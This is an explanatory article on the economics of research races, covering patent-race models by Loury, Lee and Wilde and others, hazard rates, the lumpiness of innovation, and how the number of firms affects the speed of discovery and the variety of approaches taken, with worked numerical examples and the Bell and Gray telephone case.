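# Research races: how the number of competitors affects the speed and unevenness of innovation

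## What a research race is and what can vary in it

A research race is a contest in which several firms seek the same discovery and the first to succeed takes all or most of the reward. A "firm" here may be a company, a university laboratory or a lone inventor. Economists have modelled such races with game theory since the late 1970s. Much of that work addressed the older question of which market structure produces the most innovation, a question that Pollock (2008), in *The Economics of Knowledge*, traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A related question is whether a field with few competitors advances in jumps while a field with many advances evenly. It applies to telegraphs and medicines as much as to artificial intelligence, and it is hard to answer without first specifying who is competing, what they are seeking, and what "evenly" means.

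### Bell, Gray and the telephone

On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf and amateur inventor. Hours later it received a "caveat", a formal notice of an idea not yet ready for a patent, from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment. Both documents described a way to send speech down a wire by varying the electrical resistance of the transmitter, and Bell got the patent.

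According to Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, neither Bell nor Gray set out to build a telephone. In 1872 the telegraph company Western Union had adopted a "duplex" system, which let a wire carry two messages at once, one from each end. Whoever could increase that number stood to grow rich, and both men worked on such a "multiplex" telegraph. Bell heard about Gray's work in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own. During 1875 each concluded that a wire could carry speech. Gray didn't think a telephone would make money, so he kept working on the multiplex and waited more than three months before writing down his telephone design. Bell thought the telephone was extremely important, although his financial backer also preferred the multiplex. Even after the filings, Gray could have contested Bell's claim by submitting a full patent application the next day, but he dropped the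 matter after his attorney and financial backer advised against it.

The contest between Bell and Gray was recognisably a race, with two rivals, one discovery, a large reward for being first, and each man worrying about the other's progress. But it fits the standard models rather badly. According to Pollock, these models assume that all the competitors know and share the same goal, that a known formula links spending to the chance of success, and that everyone behaves strategically. Bell and Gray came upon their discovery while pursuing a different goal, and they disagreed greatly about what it was worth.

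### The prize, the hazard rate and the tournament

The prize is the value of winning a patent, a temporary monopoly, or scientific priority. Rivalry becomes a race only if the payoff drops sharply for whoever comes second. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe payoffs that are discontinuous in the time of discovery, so being a day late costs far more than a day's profit.

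The size of that drop is an empirical question. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched US patent records for modern versions of Bell and Gray. They looked for pairs of applications, filed close together, in which the examiner rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already covered them. They found that 10 to 11% of all patents were in such a race. Races may be more common than that, because the method cannot detect those in which one side gives up early. The loser usually got a patent too, with narrower claims, since two firms' inventions tend to overlap only partly. Even so, winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related follow-on research. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson's business school, he has said that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention.

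The law also affects the size of the prize. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that when an inventor cannot exclude others who make the same discovery independently, each additional rival is likely to reduce the winner's share of the market. If the winner has a secure patent, more rivals need not reduce the prize.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a firm succeeds, given that it has not yet succeeded. If it is constant at λ per year, the chance that the firm has not succeeded after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.2 per year waits five years on average, but there is a 37% chance that it has not succeeded after five years and a 14% chance that it has not succeeded after ten.

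Models of races differ mainly in what changes a firm's hazard rate. In the best-known early ones, by Loury (1979) and by Lee and Wilde (1980), a firm's past research does not raise its present hazard rate. Such a race is *memoryless*, so a firm that has worked on the problem for ten years has the same chance of success tomorrow as an equally equipped firm that started this morning. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that this game is hardly a race at all, because no firm can be ahead. In one of their models, the hazard rate rises with accumulated experience. A firm is then behind if its expected time to discovery is longer than its rival's at equal cost, though it may still win by luck.

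In a *tournament*, by contrast, the best result at a fixed deadline wins, whatever the order of arrival. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, gave the standard model, in which contestants look for the innovation most valuable to a sponsor and the winner receives a prize that the sponsor set beforehand. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, take from Taylor the contrast between a tournament, which fixes the date and leaves the standard open, and a contest that fixes the standard and leaves the date open. The Ansari X Prize fixed the standard, so it was a race in the terms used here. It offered $10 million to the first private builder of a craft that could carry three people 100 kilometres up twice within two weeks, and a winner claimed it in 2004. An architectural competition is a tournament. Extra competitors can change when the result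 arrives in a race and how good it is in a tournament.

### Four meanings of "more competition"

The phrase "more competition" can refer to at least four quantities:

- the number of firms;
- the total effort, in money or researchers;
- the number of independent approaches, an approach being a distinct idea of how to solve the problem, so that attempts sharing an approach fail together if the idea is wrong;
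- the intensity of rivalry in the product market, where firms sell what their research has produced.

The number of competitors and the total research effort often rise together, so people confuse them, but one can change without the other. For example, the same 100 researchers could be divided among different numbers of organisations.

| Organisations | Researchers in each | Total effort | Herfindahl index |
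|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 33⅓ | 100 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

The last column measures *concentration*, the degree to which a few firms hold all the activity. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's share. From the top row to the bottom, the number of organisations rises a hundredfold and concentration falls by the same factor, but the total number of researchers stays the same. Conversely, if each of three organisations doubles its staff, total effort rises from 100 to 200 and the index does not change.

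The table has no column for approaches because the other columns do not determine them. One organisation can have its 100 researchers work on ten ideas, while a hundred organisations can all pursue the same idea after reading the same paper. Bell started from acoustics and the physiology of speech, and Gray from telegraph engineering and an accident with a battery and a bathtub, but both arrived at a transmitter that depended on an electrode in liquid.

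The table also doesn't specify how much the organisations learn from one another. A *spillover* occurs when one firm uses what another has discovered. If spillovers are full and immediate, 100 separate researchers may work much like one laboratory of 100, but without any spillovers they will repeat one another's mistakes. Spillovers also change the incentive to do the work. Deck and Kimbrough note that a firm that can easily copy its rivals' early progress may prefer to wait for them, though copying can also bring the final success sooner.

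Firms can compete in research before they compete in the product market. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms pursuing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The merger reduced the number of research rivals from two to one, although neither firm yet had such a treatment to sell. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks regulators should presume that a merger of this kind slows innovation unless the firms can show offsetting gains. He also cites the economist Jonathan Baker's principles that competition to develop the same new product encourages research, whereas a firm that expects tougher product competition after it innovates has less reason to invest. Rivalry in the product market can also increase in more than one way. Vives (2008) finds, across a range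 of models, that adding firms tends to lower what each spends on cutting its costs, while making their products closer substitutes raises it, provided that average demand for each product does not shrink.

Holding total effort at 100 is a simplification. When a new firm enters a real race, the others respond, and theorists disagree about how this affects the research each firm does. According to Pollock's survey, as firms are added, research per firm falls in Loury's model, rises in Lee and Wilde's, and stays the same in Sah and Stiglitz's (1987).

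In at least one model, however, the total stays constant on its own as the number of players changes. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies a contest in which each of N players draws results at random, as many times as it likes, at a cost c per draw. The best accepted result wins a prize W. In equilibrium, a player accepts any given draw with probability Nc/W, and so makes W/(Nc) draws on average. The N players together therefore average W/c draws, which does not depend on N. For example, a prize equal to the cost of 100 draws leads to 100 draws on average, whether two players make 50 each or ten players make ten each. This result depends on unlimited drawing. If the rules cap the number of draws, players keep some of the prize as profit, and total spending is less than the prize.

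Another reason the effect of competition is hard to measure in real industries is that market structure and research determine each other, as Gilbert points out. Where research carries very large fixed costs, only a few firms can recover them, so the field will be concentrated because of the kind of research it needs. If such a field also advances in jumps, the small number of firms may have caused them, or the costly, indivisible projects may have caused both the jumps and the concentration.

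### Three meanings of "variance"

"Variance" is just as ambiguous. Sometimes it means uncertainty about the date of one discovery. A convenient measure of this is the *relative spread*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per year, the mean wait and the standard deviation are both five years, so the relative spread is 1.

Unevenness sometimes means *lumpiness*, the degree to which the *frontier* (the best performance anyone has reached so far) advances in a few large steps instead of many small ones. It can also mean the gap between the leader and the runner-up, in performance or in time. For the telephone, that gap was a matter of hours according to Patent Office records, although few people in 1870 could have predicted the decade in which the telephone would arrive.

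All three can change at once and in different directions. Suppose a field's advances are small, arrive at random and stay secret, and are then replaced by one large advance every ten years, on an announced date and open to all. The dates of its advances become more predictable, its frontier becomes lumpier and its leader's margin shrinks.

### Measuring lumpiness

There are two ways to measure how uneven innovation is. One is the share of total progress over a period that comes from the largest steps. The other is the size of a single step divided by the average yearly gain before it, which gives the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier average rate.

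Two hypothetical fields each climb from 0 to 100 on some index in ten years. Field A gains 10 points every year. Field B gains 2 points a year for nine years and then 82 in the tenth. The largest yearly step makes up 10% of the total progress in A and 82% in B. That step equals one year of progress at the earlier rate in A and 41 years in B.

Both measures depend on the scale used for performance. If performance doubles every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, the last year accounts for half of all the progress in absolute units, which looks like a leap. The same year accounts for only a tenth of the progress when it is counted in doublings, because progress on that scale is perfectly even. Anyone who calls a field lumpy has to state the scale, and should preferably choose it before looking at the data.

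They also depend on what is counted. By Hounshell's account, the duplex telegraph effectively doubled the capacity of Western Union's network in 1872, when the only other way to add capacity was to string more wire. American telegraph wire grew from some 50,000 miles at the end of the Civil War to 250,000 miles a decade later, doubling in a little over four years. The duplex therefore equalled roughly four years of ordinary growth in network capacity. But the number of messages that one wire could carry at a time had not increased since the American telegraph began in 1844. The duplex accounts for all of the gain on that measure, and there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

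### The conjecture

The conjecture is that innovation comes in jumps when there are few competitors and progresses more smoothly when there are many. If one firm does nearly all the research, the frontier stands still between that firm's successes. If a hundred firms do it, some firm is always succeeding, and no single success moves the frontier very far.

The conjecture links the number of firms to how unevenly the frontier advances. But that unevenness could instead depend on total effort, the number of independent approaches, how freely results spill over, or the sizes of the steps the problem offers. In that case, the number of firms would have no effect of its own. The strict version of the conjecture predicts that progress should grow smoother from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the 100 researchers, their ideas and what they share with one another stay the same.

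## How the number of racing firms changes the date of a discovery

Suppose that n firms seek the same discovery independently, each with a constant hazard rate h. The chance that a given firm has not succeeded by time t is e^(−ht), so the chance that none of the n firms has succeeded is (e^(−ht))^n, or e^(−nht). This is the same as the chance that a single firm with a hazard rate of nh has not succeeded. Hazard rates therefore add up in a memoryless race, and the mean and standard deviation of the wait for the first success are both 1/(nh).

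A firm with a hazard rate of 5% a year takes 20 years on average to make a discovery, with a standard deviation of 20 years. With ten such firms, the first success takes two years on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The single firm has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding within 2.1 years and a one-in-ten chance of not having succeeded after 46 years. For the ten firms together, the corresponding times are about two and a half months and 4.6 years.

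More racers therefore make the date more predictable in years. But the mean and the standard deviation shrink together, so the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stays at 1. The late date in the example is about 22 times the early date with either one firm or ten. For an investor who needs the discovery within a decade, having ten firms instead of one raises the chance of getting it from 39% to over 99%. The extra firms don't make it any easier to guess the date to within a factor of two.

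The number of firms enters these formulas only through the product nh. One firm with a hazard rate of 50% a year therefore produces the same distribution of discovery dates as ten firms with 5% each. If each of the 100 researchers in the earlier table adds 0.2% a year to the hazard rate, the total is 20% a year. The discovery then takes five years on average, with a standard deviation of five years, whether the researchers work for one organisation or a hundred. The strict version of the conjecture fails in this model for the date of a single discovery.

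The gap between the winner and the runner-up depends on the number of firms, even when total effort stays the same. Two firms that each succeed at a rate of 25% a year take two years on average to make the discovery, as do ten firms at 5% each. If the losers carry on, the second success follows about four years later on average with two firms, because only one is still looking, and about 2.2 years later with ten, because nine are.

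### What a firm gains by trying harder

Real firms choose how much to spend, and their choices depend on how many rivals they have. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays a lump sum x at the start, which buys it a constant hazard rate h. Take one firm whose rivals have a total hazard rate of a. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−(a+h)t), and the firm's chance of succeeding at that moment is h per unit of time. A prize V that arrives at time t is worth V e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which delay reduces the value of money. Multiplying these together and adding up over all dates gives the value of the firm's expected prize. Subtracting the cost gives its expected profit:

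V h / (a + h + r) − x

The discount rate r is added to a in the denominator, so impatience lowers the firm's expected winnings as much as an extra rival with a hazard rate of r would. If the firms are very patient, r is negligible, and each firm's expected winnings are the prize multiplied by its share of the total hazard rate. As *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes, the race is then equivalent to a Tullock contest, a standard model of lobbying and similar struggles, in which a contestant's chance of winning is its share of total effort.

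Whether a rival makes the firm try harder depends on how much the firm gains from a small increase in its hazard. From the formula, that gain is V(a + r)/(a + h + r)² per unit of hazard. As a + r grows from zero, the gain rises until a + r equals h, then falls. When a + r is small, more effort adds little because the firm will almost certainly collect the prize before it loses much value. When a + r is very large, more effort also adds little because the firm will probably lose anyway.

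With two or more identical firms, each firm's rivals have a total hazard rate of (n − 1)h, which is at least h. Adding the discount rate puts every firm past the peak, so each new entrant reduces the effort of all the others. Loury shows that the total hazard rate still rises, so the discovery comes sooner. The proof relies on a stability condition, which is that when one firm raises its spending a little, the others cut theirs only slightly.

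### Costs that stop when someone succeeds

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. In their version x is a flow of spending, so much per year, and it stops as soon as any firm succeeds. (They also allow a fixed cost at the start, which can wait until the discussion of entry.) *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) gives a compact statement of the two-player case. If the players' hazard rates are x and y, the race lasts 1/(x + y) on average, and each player's expected bill is its rate of spending divided by x + y. A busier rival shortens the race and so reduces the player's own bill. With discounting and any number of rivals, the firm's expected profit becomes:

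(V h − x) / (a + h + r)

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm's effort rises with the number of firms. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes this reversal of Loury's result to how the models treat costs. In both models, a new rival makes a firm less likely to win, which lowers its expected reward. The rival also lowers the firm's expected cost in Lee and Wilde's model, but not in Loury's, where the firm has already paid.

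That explains why effort need not fall, but not why it rises. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives a condition from the model that makes the rise easier to see. Leaving fixed costs aside, a firm increases its effort until the marginal cost of hazard equals the prize minus the firm's expected profit from the race. Winning brings the prize but ends the race, so the firm gives up the profit it expected from staying in. Each new rival lowers that expected profit, so the firm has less to lose by ending the race and increases its effort. The effect is limited because a firm would drop out if its expected profit fell below zero.

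### The two models with numbers

Let the prize be 1, the discount rate 10% a year, and the hazard rate the square root of spending, so that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. Solving for the equilibrium, in which no firm would gain by changing its own spending alone, gives these results:

| Firms | Loury: lump sum per firm | Loury: expected wait (years) | Lee and Wilde: spending per firm per year | Lee and Wilde: expected wait (years) |
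|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 3.3 | 0.054 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 1.4 | 0.129 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.73 | 0.200 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.48 | 0.225 | 0.21 |

The wait gets shorter down both columns. Its standard deviation equals its mean in every row, so letting the firms choose their effort does not change the relative spread.

In Loury's model a firm spends more with one rival than with none, and the result that rivals reduce effort holds only from the second firm onwards. A lone firm, with a hazard rate of 0.30 and a discount rate of 0.10, will win the prize eventually, so extra effort only brings the date forward. One equal rival raises a + r to 0.45, against the firm's own hazard rate of 0.35, and extra effort brings a much larger return in such an even contest. This increase in spending depends on the firm being patient. With a discount rate of 100% a year, a lone firm is already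 in a hurry, and its first rival reduces its effort.

In Lee and Wilde's column, the first rival raises a firm's effort more than any later one does. Vickers's condition implies that no firm's hazard rate in this example can exceed 0.5, which corresponds to spending 0.25 a year. With ten firms, each is already close to that limit and spends only an eighth more per year than it would with five. Adding firms beyond ten speeds up the discovery almost entirely because more firms are competing. In Loury's model, the gains from adding firms shrink faster because each firm keeps cutting back as rivals enter, and halving the wait takes about four times as many firms.

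The two models' results differ less than they appear to. Vickers objects that a lump sum and a yearly flow are different kinds of quantity, and repeats Reinganum's observation that a firm in Lee and Wilde's race may well spend less in total when it has more rivals, because the race ends sooner. Here, the firm's expected spending over the whole race, before discounting, falls from 0.23 when it is alone to 0.18 with one rival, 0.09 with four and 0.05 with nine. In both models, then, a firm spends less on the discovery with nine rivals than with one.

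Which version is more realistic depends on the research. Reinganum prefers flow costs because, she argues, firms can and would stop work once a rival held a secure patent. Vickers finds it hard to choose, and sketches a model that combines both, in which a firm buys laboratories at the outset and pays researchers until someone succeeds. Even in a simplified version of that model, extra rivals could raise or lower a firm's effort. Loury's model should fit a programme better if it consists mainly of specialised equipment, and Lee and Wilde's if it consists mainly of salaries.

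The example also separates the effect of the number of firms from the effect of total effort. In Loury's model, the total hazard rate is 6.8 times as high with ten firms as with one. Total spending rises too, from 0.09 to 0.43, but a single firm that increased its budget that much would only raise its hazard rate 2.2 times. The other factor, of about 3.2, comes from dividing the money among ten firms, each of which stops before its returns have diminished very far. This benefit depends on the number of separate projects, so a single firm could also get it by dividing its budget among ten laboratories, if it could run them as separately as ten firms would. If the hazard rate were proportional to spending, dividing the money would make no difference.

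### Changing effort, and sharing the reward

Firms in these two models choose their effort once and for all. Reinganum let them adjust it in response to the date and each firm's accumulated knowledge. In her model's equilibrium, effort rises over time and does not depend on any firm's accumulated knowledge, as one would expect in a memoryless race. With perfect patent protection, effort also rises with the number of firms, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

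Vickers argues that the extra complexity of Reinganum's model adds less than it seems to. Reinganum discounts the cost of research but not the value of the prize, so the prize grows steadily more attractive relative to the cost of pursuing it. Her race also ends at a fixed date, which she calls Doomsday. When Vickers discounts both sides equally and moves Doomsday infinitely far away, effort becomes constant, because if nobody has succeeded by next year, the firms will face the same race they face today. The solution is then identical to Lee and Wilde's for the same cost function.

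The order in which firms invest can matter more. Suppose firms spend lump sums, as in Loury's model, but some invest first and others see those investments before choosing their own. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that, when firms are very patient, total investment rises the more later firms can observe, and earlier firms invest more and expect higher profits than later ones.

All of these results assume that the winner takes everything. Reinganum finds that when losers can imitate the discovery, more rivals may accelerate it or delay it. In one of her examples, imitation is free and immediate, so the innovator and imitators earn the same amount. Each of n firms receives 4/(n + 1)² of what the patent would have been worth to a monopolist, which is 44% with two firms and 3% with ten. In this example, adding rivals reduces each firm's effort throughout the race, and in the limit of infinitely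 many imitators, no firm does any research.

Competition in the product market can also shrink the prize, even if no one imitates the winner. *Innovation and product market concentration* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2017) combines Lee and Wilde's race with a market in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The winner gets a cheaper production method, and both the profit from winning and the penalty for losing depend on how many firms share the market. In one simulation, where research is very productive but the discovery lowers costs only slightly, total research spending is highest with three firms. By the paper's formulas, ten firms spend about a third less in total than three do. But this paper too uses a square-root hazard rate, and the ten firms' total hazard rate is still about one and a half times that of the three. Ten firms therefore make the discovery sooner while spending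 less, so total spending can be a poor guide to speed when the number of projects changes.

### Racing too fast

Loury finds that each firm spends more than would maximise the firms' combined profit, so discoveries come, on average, earlier than is best for the firms as a group. Extra hazard is worth V(a + r)/(a + h + r)² to the firm that buys it, but only Vr/(a + h + r)² to the group. The group gains only because the prize arrives earlier, while the firm also gains by taking the prize from a rival.

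In Loury's version of the example with two firms, only 22% of what a firm gains from a little extra speed is a gain to the two together. With ten firms, the figure is 5%. If the two firms could agree on their budgets, each would spend 0.04 instead of 0.123, and they would wait 2.5 years for the discovery instead of 1.4. Similarly, in Lee and Wilde's version, the best wait for the pair is 2.8 years, but when they race, the discovery comes in 1.4.

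Economists usually call this cost of racing "duplication of effort", which is slightly misleading for a memoryless race. Ten firms, each with a hazard rate of 5% a year, work for two years on average, or 20 firm-years in total, and one such firm works for 20 years on average. The research cost is the same, apart from discounting, because each year of each firm's work has an equal and independent chance of success. In Loury's model, the waste arises because the losers have paid in full before they learn that they have lost. In Lee and Wilde's, it arises because firms push one another to a pace at which extra speed is expensive. The expected cost of the discovery there, before discounting, rises from 23% of the prize with one firm to 47% with ten.

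Entry adds a second kind of waste because a new firm ignores how it harms the other firms' prospects. Loury finds that if returns to research diminish from the first pound, as in the example, a new firm can always expect some profit, however small, so there is no limit to the number that enter. If returns increase at first, because a laboratory must reach a certain size to be useful, entry stops once expected profits fall to zero.

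Suppose each firm in Loury's version of the example must first pay 0.05 to set up. This cost does not affect how much a firm then spends on research, so the earlier figures still apply. A tenth firm enters because it can expect to earn 0.052 before the set-up cost, but an eleventh stays out because it would earn only 0.047. The ten firms make the discovery in about half a year, but competition uses up nearly the whole value of the prize, leaving them a combined profit of 0.02 after set-up costs. A planner who wanted the highest combined profit would license only two firms and limit their research budgets to 0.04 each. The discovery would then take two and a half years, about two years longer, and the combined profit would be 0.62.

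Lee and Wilde check which of Loury's conclusions depend on the lump sum. When they replace it with flow costs, firms still spend too much and too many still enter. But it no longer follows that each firm's effort falls as the number of firms rises, or that, with free entry and an initial range of increasing returns, each firm operates below its most efficient scale. Vickers notes that with flow costs and free entry, each firm instead works harder than the pace that would give it the highest hazard rate per unit of spending.

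Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, reach a more guarded conclusion from a race like Loury's. Competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in the existing product market reduces it. They also find that research may be too fast and yet involve too little risk-taking. According to Vickers, they simplify by assuming that each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total hazard rate. Each firm then works at the efficient scale, but the market may contain too many firms or too few.

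Firms tend to hurry even when hazard rates are not constant. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) models firms that each choose a probability distribution over the date of their success, at a cost that can depend on the whole distribution. In a symmetric equilibrium, firms choose earlier dates than a planner would, so by any given deadline each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as under the planner's choice.

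The comparison counts only the prize, and Loury sets aside the possibility that a discovery is worth more to society than to the firm that makes it. It therefore doesn't show that real research races are too fast. In the two-firm version of his model above, the racing pace is right if the discovery is worth 4.5 times the prize to society, and too slow if it is worth more. With ten firms and the same costs, the pace is right at about 20 times the prize. Many discoveries may be worth more than the first multiple, and some may be worth more than the second.

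### What the models leave out

*The Timing of Innovation*, a survey by Reinganum (1989), sets out assumptions that the basic models share, including that firms are identical and that the winner takes the whole reward. If the winner doesn't take the whole reward, the effect of extra rivals can reverse, as the examples with imitation show. Three other simplifications directly affect whether the number of firms matters.

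Each firm in the table runs one project and cannot open a second laboratory when returns on the first diminish, so adding a firm is the only way to add a project. When Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let firms choose how many projects to run, they found that the market's total research did not depend on the number of firms. The models in the table also treat each project's success as independent of the others, so ten firms can never all fail because they shared the same wrong idea.

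In this model, firms learn nothing during the race. In practice, a long run of failure is evidence that the problem may be insoluble. Suppose a project is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a hazard rate of 20% a year. After ten years without success, the chance that it is feasible has fallen from 50% to 12%, and a sensible firm would consider giving up. Experience can also raise a firm's hazard rate, putting it ahead of its rivals.

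Finally, these models assume that all the firms are pursuing the same known discovery, and that one success completes it and advances the frontier by a fixed amount. They can therefore describe when the frontier will advance but not how far. A discovery that needs many successive steps would have a different spread of dates. The models also leave out discoveries that the competitors did not set out to make, such as the telephone.

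## Why more firms need not mean more independent approaches

When firms can run as many projects as they like, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model, the number of firms does not affect how many projects an industry runs or its chance of success.

The model does not include time. Every project aims at the same innovation, such as a cheaper way to make an existing product, and either succeeds or fails. If only one firm succeeds, it wins a prize. If two or more succeed, they undercut one another's prices until their customers get the whole benefit and the prize disappears. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

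Suppose a firm is considering one more project. If any of its other projects succeeds, the firm will already have the innovation, and another success will add nothing. If a rival succeeds, there will be no prize left to win. The extra project therefore benefits the firm only if every other project in the industry fails, no matter who owns them.

Suppose each project costs 4 and has an independent 10% chance of success, and the prize is 100. With eight projects under way, a ninth has a 4.3% chance of being the only success (0.1 × 0.9⁸). Its expected return is 4.3, so some firm will run it. A tenth would have an expected return of only 3.9, so no firm will run it.

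| Firms | Projects per firm | Chance of innovation | Chance that exactly one firm succeeds | Combined expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61% | 61% | 25.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 43% | 7.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 61% | 39% | 2.7 |

The number of firms does affect who benefits. With nine firms, there is more than a one-in-five chance that two or more succeed. When that happens, customers gain at the firms' expense.

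Firms in the full model also choose how much to spend on each project. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best amount doesn't depend on the number of firms or the size of the prize, so a bigger prize leads to more projects of the same size. In the example, doubling the prize to 200 raises the number of projects from nine to sixteen and the chance of innovation to 81%. An innovation that cuts costs is usually worth more to society than the profit one firm can make from it, so Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the industry runs too few projects, however many firms it contains.

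### What the result depends on

The argument does not require independent projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1987) show in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* that it still holds when projects use different technologies and tend to fail together, because a firm still cares only about whether its extra project would be the only one to succeed. They add that the relative sizes of the firms need not matter either, so one firm could run eight of the nine projects and another the ninth.

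The argument assumes that firms can run all the projects they want. Sah and Stiglitz concede that firms that face limits on what they can do may run projects at an inefficient scale. Their rivals may then respond with inefficient projects, and the industry can settle on a different set of projects. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms'*, disputes that the strong form of the result holds in a wide range of situations. The example also assumes that a lone firm is not already earning monopoly profits from the old method. If it were, success would add less than the full prize, and the firm would run fewer projects.

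The price war is the most important condition. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) includes a case without one, in which the firms form a cartel that fixes the price and divides sales equally. A firm that succeeds cuts its costs on its own share of sales, whether or not its rivals also succeed. With more firms, each has a smaller share and no reason to run more projects than before, so the industry's total number of projects can rise or fall.

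In another case, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, so a successful firm still earns something extra when a rival also succeeds. Each project again has a 10% chance of success. In the solution to their example, a lone firm runs about 10 projects, four firms run about 23 in total, and ten firms run about 12 in total. The first few entrants add to the total because each wants the innovation for itself. After that, each firm sells so little that cutting costs is hardly worthwhile. The chance of at least one success rises from 65% with one firm to 92% with four, then falls to 72% with ten.

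Farrell and colleagues find that patents can lead a firm to spread its research across more than one method even when specialising would be more efficient. Suppose two methods would cut costs equally, and a patent on one does not block the other. A firm that expects to succeed with one method still has a reason to patent the other, because that would keep its rival out of the market, even though the second success would not cut costs any further.

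### How organisations choose projects

Farrell and colleagues also ask why a single organisation can't do everything a group of firms would do. Part of their answer is that an organisation has to choose which ideas to fund, and its structure affects which ones it rejects.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a project must win the approval of several reviewers in turn. Suppose a fifth of all proposals are good, and each reviewer approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If a proposal needs three approvals, 46% of the accepted projects are good, but the firm rejects 78% of the good proposals. Sah and Stiglitz called the opposite structure, in which one favourable review is enough, a polyarchy. With three reviewers, a polyarchy would accept 94% of the good proposals and 78% of the bad ones. A field with many independent funders is closer to a polyarchy, since an inventor rejected by one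 can try another.

Stricter review can raise the industry's chance of success. In a simulation with these approval rates, a project cost of 5 and a prize of 300, each extra layer of review does so if reviews are free. If each review costs 0.8, extra layers reduce the number of projects and the chance of success, and with more than two layers the firms do no research. A firm with more to gain from success runs more projects and can spread the fixed cost of a layer across them, so it tends to have more layers. A few large firms may therefore reject ideas that one of many small firms would have tried. The number of firms matters because it affects how many separate chances an idea has to be accepted.

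### Approaches and implementations

Counting projects can overstate the number of independent approaches when several projects share one. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, distinguish an approach from an implementation, which is a particular attempt to make the approach work. Google, IBM, Rigetti and Intel have all tried to build quantum computers from superconducting circuits, while IonQ uses trapped ions. The first four companies build their circuits differently, but all four attempts will fail if the shared approach cannot work.

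Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how far an industry can concentrate on one idea. Arora and colleagues count 125 drug projects that firms started between 1998 and 2008. Forty-nine relied on the hypothesis that a protein called beta-amyloid causes the disease, and another 22 on the cholinergic hypothesis, which concerns a chemical messenger in the brain. US regulators have approved three drugs that target beta-amyloid, but Arora and colleagues describe the drugs' benefits as very modest.

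Suppose each of the 49 beta-amyloid projects had a 5% chance of success. If the projects were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%. Now suppose that the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right and that, if it is, each project has a 10% chance of success. Each project's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 50%. Adding more firms that pursue the same hypothesis could not raise it above 50%.

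### Why rivals choose similar approaches

Some duplication is useful, because a good approach can fail if a team implements it badly. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) ask whether competition produces too much duplication. In their model, two research teams each choose a project, represented as a point on a line. Projects close together tend to do well or badly together, and projects far from the middle are unusual and cost more. The team with the better result takes the whole prize, and society benefits only from that result.

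Dasgupta and Maskin find that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. When a team moves away from its rival's project, the chance that one team will succeed where the other fails goes up. Society benefits whichever team succeeds, but the team that moved gains nothing when only its rival does.

They reach the same conclusion in a simpler version, where all projects cost the same, each either succeeds or fails, and the unusual ones are less likely to succeed. For example, let the chance of success be 40% in the middle of the line, falling along a smooth curve to 35% halfway to either end, and let the teams split the prize if both succeed. Solving the model gives these choices:

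| | Each project's chance of success | Correlation between the projects | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival teams | 39% | 0.80 | 44% |
| Best pair for society | 35% | 0.50 | 46% |

The better pair consists of two individually worse projects. The loss from competition is small in this example but would be larger if the unusual projects were almost as promising as the usual one.

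The same kind of prize can also lead each team to choose a project that is too risky. Suppose a rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. If a team switches from a project with that same range to one equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6, its average result stays the same, but its expected winnings rise by 0.28. About a fifth of that gain comes at the expense of the rival, which now loses more often when it has an excellent result. Each competing team can therefore take too much risk even while the teams as a group fail to spread their risks.

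The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several people make independently, as Bell and Gray did. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that multiples alone do not prove that research is too similar, since a sensible planner would also pay for some parallel work. They tentatively conclude that competition produces too many multiples.

Their model fixes the number of teams at two, so it can't show what happens when that number changes. Letina (2016) takes up this question in *The road not taken*, with a model in which exactly one approach is right, each is equally likely to be the right one, and some cost more to pursue than others. Firms that pursued the right approach get the innovation, and the rest can no longer compete. Cheap approaches attract several firms and expensive ones attract few or none.

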